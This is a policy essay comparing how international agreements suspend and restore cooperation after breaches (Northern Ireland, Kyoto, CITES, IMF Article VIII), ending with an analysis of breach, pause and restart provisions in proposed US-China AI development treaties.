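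In 2000 and 2001 the power to suspend probably protected the settlement. It kept Trimble available as First Minister and gave the IRA twelve more weeks to make its first move. It also rewarded brinkmanship. Unionists learned that threatening to resign could remove Sinn Féin from government, and everyone saw that a six-week deadline might last eighteen weeks. All the parties in the Assembly lost their posts because of an armed group that most of them had nothing to do with.

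The parties behaved in much the same way during the later collapses, when there was no suspension power, so it is harder to blame that power for the brinkmanship. The rule that neither top minister can serve alone gave them equally strong leverage. British ministers could use a suspension to put off an election, but not to make two parties govern together.

### Kyoto: out of the market until the accounts are right

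The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialized countries for 2008 to 2012. Each country received an allowance, divided into units of one tonne, and could buy more units from countries with some to spare. Only countries that met the reporting standards could trade, because a country that underreported its emissions could sell units it needed to cover them.

A Compliance Committee with two branches policed these rules. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, describes the facilitative branch as an "early warning system" for countries likely to miss their targets. The enforcement branch worked more like a court. UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012), from the UN climate body, sets out its procedure using Croatia's case:

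1. Experts from other countries review the reports and send any serious problem to the branch.
2. The branch hears the country and issues a preliminary finding, followed by a final decision.
3. The final decision immediately bars the country from buying or selling units.
4. The country has three months to submit a plan for repairing the problem.
5. When the branch is satisfied with the repair, it votes to reinstate the country.

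Croatia lost its right to trade only three months after the reviewers finished their report. The reviews took longer. According to a similar UNFCCC note, Romania filed its report in April 2010 and the reviewers finished in May 2011.

Most of the dates in the table come from the Climate Litigation Database's entries on Greece (*Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*), Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine.

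| Country | Problem | Suspended | Reinstated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Weak system for measuring emissions | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | Claimed too large an allowance | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | Emissions report below standard | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | Poor data on land use and forestry | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
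| Ukraine | Inconsistent land data | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Faulty reporting | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |
| Liechtenstein | Missed the deadline for handing in units | 4 February 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 7½ months |

Every country in the table repaired its breach. The branch also opened a case against Canada in 2008 over its registry of units, and dropped it once the registry was working. The UNFCCC lists later cases on Slovakia, Monaco, Kazakhstan and, for a second time, Ukraine. Kazakhstan had never qualified to trade, and the repair plan it submitted in January 2020 had shortcomings, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Kazakhstan under the Kyoto Protocol*.

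Most of the repairs were cheap. A government had to hire competent staff, measure its forests properly and submit the figures again. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine also had a lot to gain from reinstatement, because the collapse of their heavy industry after 1990 had left them with millions of spare units to sell. A country without spare units would have had less reason to make the repairs quickly.

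Reinstatement still required a vote, and the branch sometimes had too few members present to hold one. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) records that this happened at three meetings between November 2011 and March 2012. The branch collected the missing votes electronically, including those needed to reinstate Ukraine. Otherwise, a country that had corrected its breach might have stayed suspended until enough members could travel to Bonn.

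### Why Croatia took 26 months

The problem in Croatia's case was its base-year emissions, not its staff or data. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to the figure the treaty used to calculate its allowance. Because the allowance for each of the five years was 95% of that figure, the addition gave it about 16.6 million extra units in total. Croatia relied on an earlier decision under the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol's parent treaty, but the branch ruled that the decision did not apply to Kyoto.

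Croatia appealed to the conference of all the treaty's members in January 2010 and refused to submit a repair plan while the appeal was pending. The suspension stayed in force. The conference failed to reach a decision in December 2010, and Croatia withdrew its appeal in August 2011. Its first plan did not satisfy the branch. In December 2011 it accepted the reviewers' figures, and the branch reinstated it six weeks later.

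The test for Croatia's return was at least as clear as Ukraine's, and Croatia could have met it with a letter at any time in those 26 months. Croatia took longer than Ukraine because sending the letter meant giving up a legal claim worth 16.6 million tonnes.

### Emitting too much

The penalty for exceeding the emissions limit was harsher on paper. After the final review, a country had 100 days to buy enough units to cover its emissions. If it was still short, it had to make up the difference plus 30% in the next commitment period, submit a plan and stop selling units. A country 10 million tonnes over its limit would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. Over a five-year period, the extra 30% is like borrowing at about 5.4% interest a year.

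The debt could constrain a country only if it accepted a strict enough target for the next period. Governments negotiated the targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020, before the review of the first was finished, so a country expecting a deduction could hold out for a looser target or refuse one altogether. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained in the treaty but took no target for the second period, so there would have been nothing to deduct from if they had exceeded their first limits.

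Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol instead of meeting its target. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose far above it. In December 2011 its environment minister put the cost of meeting the target at about $14 billion, and Canada gave the required year's notice. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. The enforcement branch could not consider a missed target until the period was over, and by then Canada had left. The facilitative branch exchanged letters with Canada during 2012 and prepared to close the matter.

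When the branch did impose the 30% penalty, on Liechtenstein, the country had enough units to cover its emissions. UNFCCC's *Preliminary Finding on Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2024) explains that Liechtenstein missed the 9 September 2023 deadline for handing in the units because of changes to its registry. Because it had handed in none, all 1,558,777 tonnes of its emissions counted as excess. The branch ordered a deduction of 1.3 times that amount, about 2.03 million tonnes, from the next commitment period, although there was no next period.

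The branch approved Liechtenstein's plan and arranged for the registry to accept the units late, "on an exceptional basis", according to UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025). Liechtenstein handed them in exactly two years after the deadline. The rules contained no such exception, and if the branch had followed them strictly, Liechtenstein might have remained in breach permanently despite having enough units.

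That was the last open case. UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025) notes that the branch planned no further meetings and recommended that the treaty's members consider closing the Compliance Committee. The Paris Agreement, which now covers most of the same countries, has a committee that cannot suspend anyone. C2ES, an American climate policy group, counts 208 failures to meet the agreement's procedural duties in 2025, with roughly 59 cases still pending in August 2026.

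### CITES: a recommendation that closes the market

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, came into force in 1975 and has 185 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). It bans commercial trade in species threatened with extinction and requires permits for a larger group that unchecked trade could threaten.

The text of CITES contains no penalty for breach, but its members created one by resolution. When a country breaks the rules, the secretariat first tries to resolve the problem. If that fails, it tells the Standing Committee, a smaller group that runs the treaty between conferences. The resolution lets the committee consult the country and then recommend that all members suspend trade with it in the species concerned. In more serious cases, the committee recommends suspending all commercial trade with the country in species that CITES covers.

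No CITES member has to follow a recommendation to suspend trade with an offending country, but the big importers usually do. They lose little by refusing a few shipments, and their customs officers can do it without the offender's help. The UN sanctions on Iran impose far stricter legal duties, but governments with strong reasons to trade with Iran ignore them.

The condition for lifting a suspension depends on the breach. A country that has failed to send annual reports has to send them, and a country with no wildlife trade law has to pass one. A country that exports more of a species than its wild population can sustain has to set a safe quota or manage the population better, and it is harder to judge whether it has done so.

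In April 1991 CITES recommended a ban on all wildlife trade with Thailand, which had no adequate law against smuggling. Thailand passed one, and the ban ended after about a year. Mexico's suspension in 2023 lasted only 17 days. Mexico had failed to stop illegal fishing for the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars, and the nets were also drowning the last vaquitas, the world's rarest porpoises. The suspension began on 27 March, after the CITES secretariat rejected Mexico's plan to stop the fishing, and CITES lifted it after Mexico submitted a better plan. CITES required only an adequate plan, and the nets were still in the water when the suspension ended, so Mexico's quick return is weak evidence that the vaquitas were any safer.

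Overall results are harder to measure. CITES regularly reviews suspensions that have lasted more than two years, and four of these, all for plants, were still under review in March 2022. That November the Standing Committee examined three plant cases. It released Nepal (a medicinal herb) and Paraguay (a timber tree) from review, but kept India's red sanders, another timber tree, under review for another year.

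The figure of two releases out of three does not measure how often countries return to compliance. Countries that fix the problem quickly never reach the two-year review, so these figures leave out the easiest successes. But a country can sometimes satisfy the committee by agreeing to export nothing, which ends the case without improving its management of the species. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, half a century after the treaty came into force, critics still fault it for weak enforcement and for members that have not passed the necessary laws.

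### Cost, clarity and exit

| | What the offender had to do | Test for return | What it gained by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | End the IRA's armed campaign and accept the police | None in law; a minister decided | A party could close the Executive by resigning |
| Kyoto, reporting | Better data; for Croatia, giving up a claim | Precise | Nothing, since leaving also meant losing the market |
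| Kyoto, emissions | Repay 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne | Precise | Freedom from the debt |
| CITES | Pass a law, send reports or manage a species better | Clear for laws and reports, looser for plans | Little, since members still ask for equivalent permits |

How much a party had to give up explains how long restoration took better than how clear the test was. Ukraine and Croatia faced the same Kyoto enforcement branch under the same rules, and Croatia took five times as long because it had more to give up. Northern Ireland required the largest concessions and also had the vaguest test, so we can't tell which of the two prolonged its suspension. Even if the IRA had known exactly what it had to do in October 2002, it might still have needed years to bring its members along.

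A clear test for ending a suspension removes one source of delay, because nobody can add new demands after the offender has met the old ones. Thailand added such demands for Cambodia within a day in November 2025. But negotiators tend to choose tests that are easy to check, such as whether a country has produced a plan, a law or a set of figures. A country can pass these tests while the harm that led to the suspension continues, as Mexico did. The Independent Monitoring Commission avoided this problem by judging conduct over several years, but that took intelligence files and £6.2 million.

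An offender also weighs what it must do to make amends against what it would lose by leaving. Canada owed a large debt under Kyoto and had no spare units to sell, so it lost little by withdrawing except some goodwill. The United Arab Emirates withdrew from CITES in 1988, three years after the treaty's members had started to refuse its wildlife trade. But members may trade with an outsider only if it issues permits comparable to their own, so leaving did not reopen the market, and the Emirates rejoined in 1990.

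## Do the rules cause compliance, or do compliant states adopt them?

Every country suspended from emissions trading for breaching Kyoto's reporting rules later corrected the breach and regained the right to trade. The suspensions may have caused the corrections, or the countries may have been about to correct their figures anyway. We can't tell which without knowing what the same countries would have done without the rule.

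### Why a simple comparison misleads

A suspension rule that deters breaches can appear to cause them if negotiators add it only where they expect trouble. In a hypothetical set of 100 fishing treaties, 50 cover valuable fish that governments are strongly tempted to cheat over. Of these treaties, 60% would be breached without the rule and 30% with it. In the other 50, governments have little to gain by cheating, and 4% are breached with or without the rule. If negotiators add the rule only to the first 50, a researcher who compares the two groups will find 15 breached treaties with the rule and two without it, even though the rule prevented 15 breaches.

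Selection can also make a rule look more effective than it is. If only governments that already intend to comply will accept a penalty, treaties with the rule will have fewer breaches even if the rule has no effect. This bias may affect trade or climate treaties. For ceasefires, Fortna's finding that states invest more in the hardest cases suggests the opposite bias, which makes rules look less effective than they are.

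When a threat works, there is also no breach to record. In the invented example, the rule prevents 15 breaches that nobody can identify. A researcher who studies only the treaties where a government invoked the rule will see the 15 cases in which it failed to deter. The Iran snapback, the WTO's retaliation cases and the Kyoto suspensions are all such cases.

### Management or enforcement?

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether penalties matter much. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody could test it. A tally of compliance would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

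They give three reasons for the assumption. Officials have too little time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so they follow the existing rule unless something important changes. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright breach has to persuade colleagues who expect to comply. And states negotiate treaties to suit their interests.

On this view, most breaches have causes other than defection, such as ambiguous text, a lack of means to comply, or changed social and economic conditions. Sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect, so the better remedies are clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state does. If a broken scale caused Norra's excess catch, Sund would do better to help pay for a new scale than to close its ports.

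Downs and colleagues reply that a high rate of compliance with little enforcement may only mean that the treaties demand little, since states choose which treaties to sign. They give the example of a school board member checking whether budget cuts have harmed the district's orchestras. She hears very few mistakes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

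They find that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The SALT II arms agreement allowed each superpower to increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

They also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Neither vague treaty wording nor a lack of means to comply can explain these overweight ships.

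Their best example is oil pollution from tankers, which supporters of the management view also cite. From 1954 to 1978, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships routinely broke the limits. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. This comparison is more convincing than most because the industry and the problem stayed the same while the rule changed. But detection and punishment improved together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

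The enforcement view also has problems. Arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, and START reduced the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing, so similar cuts might have happened without them. They may be right, but discounting the treaties also removes the clearest counterexamples to their theory. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and domestic political change have done more for compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

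Kyoto offers some support for both the management view and the enforcement view. Romania's poor forestry data fits the management view, although the chance to sell spare units also gave Romania a reason to improve the data. Canada's withdrawal fits the enforcement view. Help and clear procedures seem most useful when a state would comply if it could, and much less useful when it gains by breaking its promise.

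### The IMF exchange: one treaty, several answers

A dispute between studies of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty shows how much correcting for selection can change a result. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and faces no formal sanction if it breaks the promise. The studies therefore measure the effect of a legal commitment rather than a suspension rule, but selection would be a problem in studying any clause that states choose to accept.

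*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that the commitment had a substantial effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) argued that selection accounted for much of that effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replied in the same journal issue, and *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues 2018) later tried to resolve the disagreement.

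The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII imposed restrictions on payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

| Estimate | How it handles selection | Reduction in the chance of restricting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | It doesn't | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
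| von Stein | Also models unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Compares signatories with similar non-signatories | 24.2 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured reasons with looser assumptions | 5.9 points for signatories; 10.5 for non-signatories, had they signed |

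Von Stein found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. The share of countries with restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had lifted most of its restrictions. If a country stops overfishing in 2020 and joins a fishing treaty in 2024, a researcher who compares members with non-members will credit the treaty with a change that happened before the country joined.

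Some reasons for signing are also hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein models the decisions to sign and to restrict payments jointly, so that an unmeasured factor can affect both. She then asks how an average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. She calculates that selection accounts for between 31% and 95% of the effect estimated by the standard method. She concludes that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because getting ready to sign is demanding enough to keep out governments that don't intend to comply.

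Simmons and Hopkins reply that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty. They also reran von Stein's model without its correction for unmeasured factors, and the estimate for a country one year past its last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other modelling choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

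They matched countries that signed with countries that did not but had similar records of restrictions, economies and openness to trade and capital. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories they studied. The 95% confidence interval around their estimate of 24.2 points runs from 3.9 to 43.1, so the true effect could be small or very large. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences between countries.

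Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. They find that signing had a smaller effect than Simmons found, but that it lasted about a decade. They also estimate that signing would have changed non-signatories' behaviour more than it changed signatories', and take this as evidence of screening, since the countries with the most to change stayed out. However, correcting for unmeasured factors hardly alters their estimate for signatories and raises the one for non-signatories from 5.7 to 10.5 points, whereas von Stein's correction lowered the estimate. Their estimate of how unmeasured factors link signing to restrictions is also too imprecise to show whether the link is positive, negative or zero.

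Signing Article VIII probably made some difference, but after nearly two decades of work on the same data, estimates still range from about 6 to 24 points. Studies of suspension clauses usually have fewer cases and worse data, so a single corrected figure from one of them deserves at least as much caution.

### Punishment that the treaty does not mention

Researchers who compare treaties with and without punishment clauses also need to know whether the treaties without them really have no punishment. Koremenos, who found formal punishment provisions in a third of agreements, suggests that agreements without such provisions often have punishment anyway.

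She built a statistical model to predict which of her 234 agreements would have punishment provisions. These provisions were more likely where members could gain by cheating, where governments might struggle to keep their promises at home, and where more than two states took part. The model classified 85% of the agreements correctly. Thirteen agreements had no punishment provision even though the model predicted one.

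Koremenos argues that many agreements without written penalties rely on informal punishment. Their members differ more in military strength and in how democratic they are than the members of agreements with written penalties. States with very different governments find it hard to agree on a penalty in advance, and a powerful state may prefer to decide each case for itself.

States have had wide discretion in enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran but not on Syria, which had the support of Russia and China. In 1975 West Germany agreed to help Brazil, which had not joined the treaty, build nuclear power plants. The United States considered strong sanctions, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger objected to treating a close ally that way.

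Informal punishment can make written clauses look less useful than they are. Suppose members breach 20% of treaties when they expect punishment of any kind, and 50% when they expect none. If 40% of the treaties without a clause have informal punishment, the breach rate for that group is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%. A researcher comparing this group with treaties that have a clause would find that the clause cuts breaches by 18 percentage points, when expecting punishment actually cuts them by 30.

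Koremenos's evidence is suggestive but limited. An agreement may be among the 13 only because the model misclassified it. So far she has found some form of enforcement in five of them and a clear failure of cooperation in one. Her theory is hard to disprove, because the absence of punishment could mean that the threat of it worked.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Trigger | Who decides | Automatic or voted | Penalty | Restart test | Outcome |
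|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus Waters Treaty | Attack at Pahalgam | India | Neither | Whole treaty | End of support for terrorism, as India judges it | Tribunal found no valid suspension; India continues it |
| Mindanao ceasefire, 2008 | Attacks by rebel commanders | Joint committees, then negotiators | Neither | None agreed | None | Collapse, then a rebuilt ceasefire |
| Israel–Lebanon ceasefire | Alleged violation | No one; a committee monitors | Neither | None agreed | None | Strikes continued |
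| WTO | Failure to obey a ruling | Panel and appeal judges; arbitrators set the amount | Automatic unless all members object | Usually equivalent to the harm | Removal of the measure, or a settlement | Mixed; appeals can now block it |
| Iran nuclear deal | Complaint by one participant | The complainant | Automatic unless the Council votes otherwise | All the earlier UN sanctions | New Council resolution | Sanctions returned; Russia and China reject them |
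| New START | Russian complaints about US conduct | Russia | Neither | Inspections and data | End of US support for Ukraine; wider talks | Expired in 2026 |
| Inter-Korean agreement | Satellite launch | South Korea | Neither | No-fly zone, later everything | "Mutual trust" | Not restored by the end of 2025 |
| Thailand–Cambodia declaration | Landmine blast | Thailand | Neither | Main parts of the declaration | Changing demands, then 72 hours of ceasefire | Fighting, then a return |
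| Black Sea grain deal | Drone attack | Russia | Neither | Russia's participation | Written guarantee | Return in four days; ended in 2023 |
| Northern Ireland | Crises over IRA weapons and alleged spying | British minister | Minister's order | Whole Assembly | None in law | Assembly returned in 2007 |
| Kyoto, reporting | Expert review | Enforcement branch | Voted finding, then automatic | Right to trade units | Repair, confirmed by a vote | Suspended countries returned |
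| Kyoto, emissions | Too few units | Enforcement branch | Voted finding, then automatic | 1.3 tonnes per excess tonne | Repayment from the next allowance | Canada left first |
| CITES | Unresolved breach | Standing Committee | Committee recommendation | Trade in one species or many | A law, reports or a plan | Often a return, sometimes after years |

The better outcomes under agreed procedures in the table may reflect the kinds of dispute involved rather than the procedures themselves. Most of the worst outcomes are in cases where one government acted alone, but those cases involve wars, weapons and territory. Most of the better ones are in trade, emissions reporting and wildlife, where many disputes were about money, paperwork or the text of a law. An enforcement branch like the Kyoto Protocol's would probably not have stopped the fighting on the Thai–Cambodian border.

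The trade rules may also have survived for reasons outside the rules themselves. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (Nzelibe 2018) argues that treaties last longer when domestic groups had to fight over them, because the winners keep defending what they won. Exporters fought hard for trade agreements, whereas investment treaties often passed with little opposition and later suffered a wave of withdrawals. If that is right, exporters' efforts could explain both why the trade system has strong penalties and why governments stay in it. The article appeared before the United States disabled the WTO's appeals process, but governments have still not abandoned the trade agreements.

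One safer conclusion is that voting rules affect who can block a penalty. The UN sanctions on Iran, for example, returned even though Russia and China objected.

There is also reasonable evidence that a credible penalty can help end a breach. Congress repealed the last of its protected export tax breaks and its meat labelling rules, each when retaliation was close, and a general willingness to comply doesn't explain that timing.

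Comparing cases within one agreement avoids the problem that different states choose different clauses. Comparisons of Croatia with Ukraine under Kyoto, and of Russia's two departures from the grain deal, suggest that what a state has at stake strongly affects whether and when it returns. These comparisons can't show how any of these states would have behaved under different rules.

The evidence does not establish that suspension rules deter breaches in the first place. Governments have seldom retaliated under WTO rules, but this could be because the threat of retaliation works, because most disputes are easy to settle, or because complainants see little point in retaliating. Iran's early compliance with the nuclear deal also has several possible explanations.

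### Research that could settle it

The best test would use a change in enforcement that most states did not choose. The breakdown of WTO appeals in December 2019 comes close. Some pairs of members later agreed to send appeals to arbitration, which preserved their access to binding rulings, while other pairs lost it. A researcher could compare how often governments in each group raised tariffs above their agreed ceilings before and after the change. Because members chose whether to join the arbitration agreement, the researcher would also need to check that the two groups had behaved similarly before 2019. Counting complaints would not work, because governments have less reason to file one when the other side can block the result.

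Changes of government offer another test, since a new government inherits commitments it did not choose. If governments that dislike a commitment still do what it requires more often than similar governments in countries that never made it, the commitment is probably constraining them. Warren and co-authors found that a shift in the governing party's politics, to the left or to the right, affects whether a country complies with Article VIII.

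A large comparison of treaties would need to record informal punishment, how much each side could gain by cheating, and suspected breaches that the parties settled quietly. It would also need many more cases than researchers have now. Suppose a suspension rule cuts the share of treaties that suffer a breach from 30% to 20%. Even if the rule were assigned at random, a study would need about 290 treaties with the rule and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That total is more than twice Koremenos's whole sample.

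## What proposed AI agreements say about breach, pause and restart

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of early October, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a binding limit on AI development or a procedure for handling breaches. AI companies paused and resumed some training in 2026 on terms they set themselves.

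Researchers outside government have gone much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause AI development and later restart it under shared supervision. In a paper published the same month, Finke asks when such limits should end.

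Retaliating in kind, as Norra could by overfishing when Sund does, suits an AI pause badly. If one country secretly resumes development and the other responds by suspending the agreement, both are racing again. Neither Scher's draft nor Plan A uses this remedy, and Finke says little about breach.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A party's complaint, or "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence | Activity that alarms another power, or a loss of transparency | Not specified |
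| Who decides | A council, at first only the US and China; any party may act alone in the last resort | Each government for itself | The parties, on when to relax the limit |
| Escalation | Explanation, inspection, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Protest, ordinary pressure, then destruction of chips | Ordinary sanctions or the UN Security Council |
| Consequence | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or attack | Loss of computing capacity built since the deal | Mainly damage to reputation |
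| Restart of development | When the council agrees | Both countries raise a ceiling together | After five years, on conditions written by then |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips | Either side may destroy the other's new capacity | 4 months' notice |

### A treaty with force as the last step

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make AI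 more capable.

A party that suspects a breach notifies the accused state and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this procedure draws, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Council and ask for an inspection. Once the Council calls an inspection, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may search anyone who leaves the site.

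The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. An accused party can block a finding in the same way when a ceasefire commission is made up of the parties. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries everything the technical staff learn and relying on the two countries' intelligence services to check the rest.

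If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may take them when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules or is about to start. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

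A state may attack before the Council makes its finding. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. The attack ends when the coalition certifies that the threat has gone, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the danger has passed.

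The Council then reviews the attack and can penalize the attacker if it finds the attack was unnecessary or excessive. If the United States had bombed a Chinese data centre, the Council's two founding members would be the attacker and the target. An attack based on a false alarm would also do damage that no restart rule could undo, and Article XII provides no compensation.

The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. This precedent is discouraging, because Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the strikes.

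### Lifting the limits, and leaving

The draft treaty has no end date and no fixed test for allowing development to resume. Scher and his co-authors suggest several possible conditions:

- a research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend)
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
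- a single AI development project under global monitoring

The Council can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either founding member could keep the ban in place indefinitely. This rule is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. A conference of all the parties would review the treaty every three years.

This draft lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice, on the same ground of extraordinary events as in New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike those treaties, it requires the departing state to use the 12 months to place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. The other parties must be able to certify that the state cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. The state may still face Protective Actions after withdrawing.

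The draft cites no ready precedent for these terms, but gives North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason for them. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up its chips first. If it refuses, the other parties can respond only with sanctions and force, which would be extremely dangerous to use against the United States or China. The draft mentions alternatives that would be in place before a dispute begins, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

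### Objections to the draft, and the replies

The ban on research is one of the most contentious parts of the plan. Scher and his co-authors agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power would soon fail without one. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for the plan to require monitoring.

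Another objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in existence. A country that openly broke the agreement could use them to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. They are optimistic that verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough, but a treaty's text cannot create that willingness.

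Critics also worry that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The paper replies that the present course is worse, because a private company might end up with superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. It suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared oversight.

One proposal calls for an agreement that can last for decades, which leaders could shorten if alignment research went well. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do this research themselves. The proposal allows for a longer period because early systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to try.

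One proposal accepts that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such an agreement, so it sketches six stages, starting with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures. The second stage includes secure channels between senior AI officials and advance notice of large training runs, and binding limits come only in later stages. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage.

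### Plan A: pause, restart, pause again

Under Plan A, the United States and China declare where their AI chips are and move them to data centres that both can audit. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world then temporarily stops training new models, and a long negotiation follows.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes the restart. In its scenario, companies begin training more capable models in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the most capable human experts. Those systems then work on making more powerful AI safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

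The plan restarts development fairly early because its authors doubt the deal would last. Alexander points to the short life of the Iran nuclear deal and the expiry of New START. He also reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would probably need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which also limits how long the two countries can wait.

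Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* how the proposed deal would handle a breach. Each government would regulate its own companies, and no international body would rule on complaints. The companies would publish what happens in their research data centres, so that foreign governments, scientists and competitors could look for dangerous work.

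Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to learn continuously on the job, which might also break existing safety methods. The United States would ask the Chinese regulator to stop the company. If the regulator refused, the United States could threaten tariffs or other ordinary penalties. It would use the last step, which Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction, only if it were frightened enough.

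The two countries would prepare for this step in one or both of two ways. Each could build its new chips so that they stop working unless the other country keeps sending a code. Each could also put its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal collapsed, the other country's troops could seize them, and the owners would probably destroy their chips first. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on American or Chinese soil.

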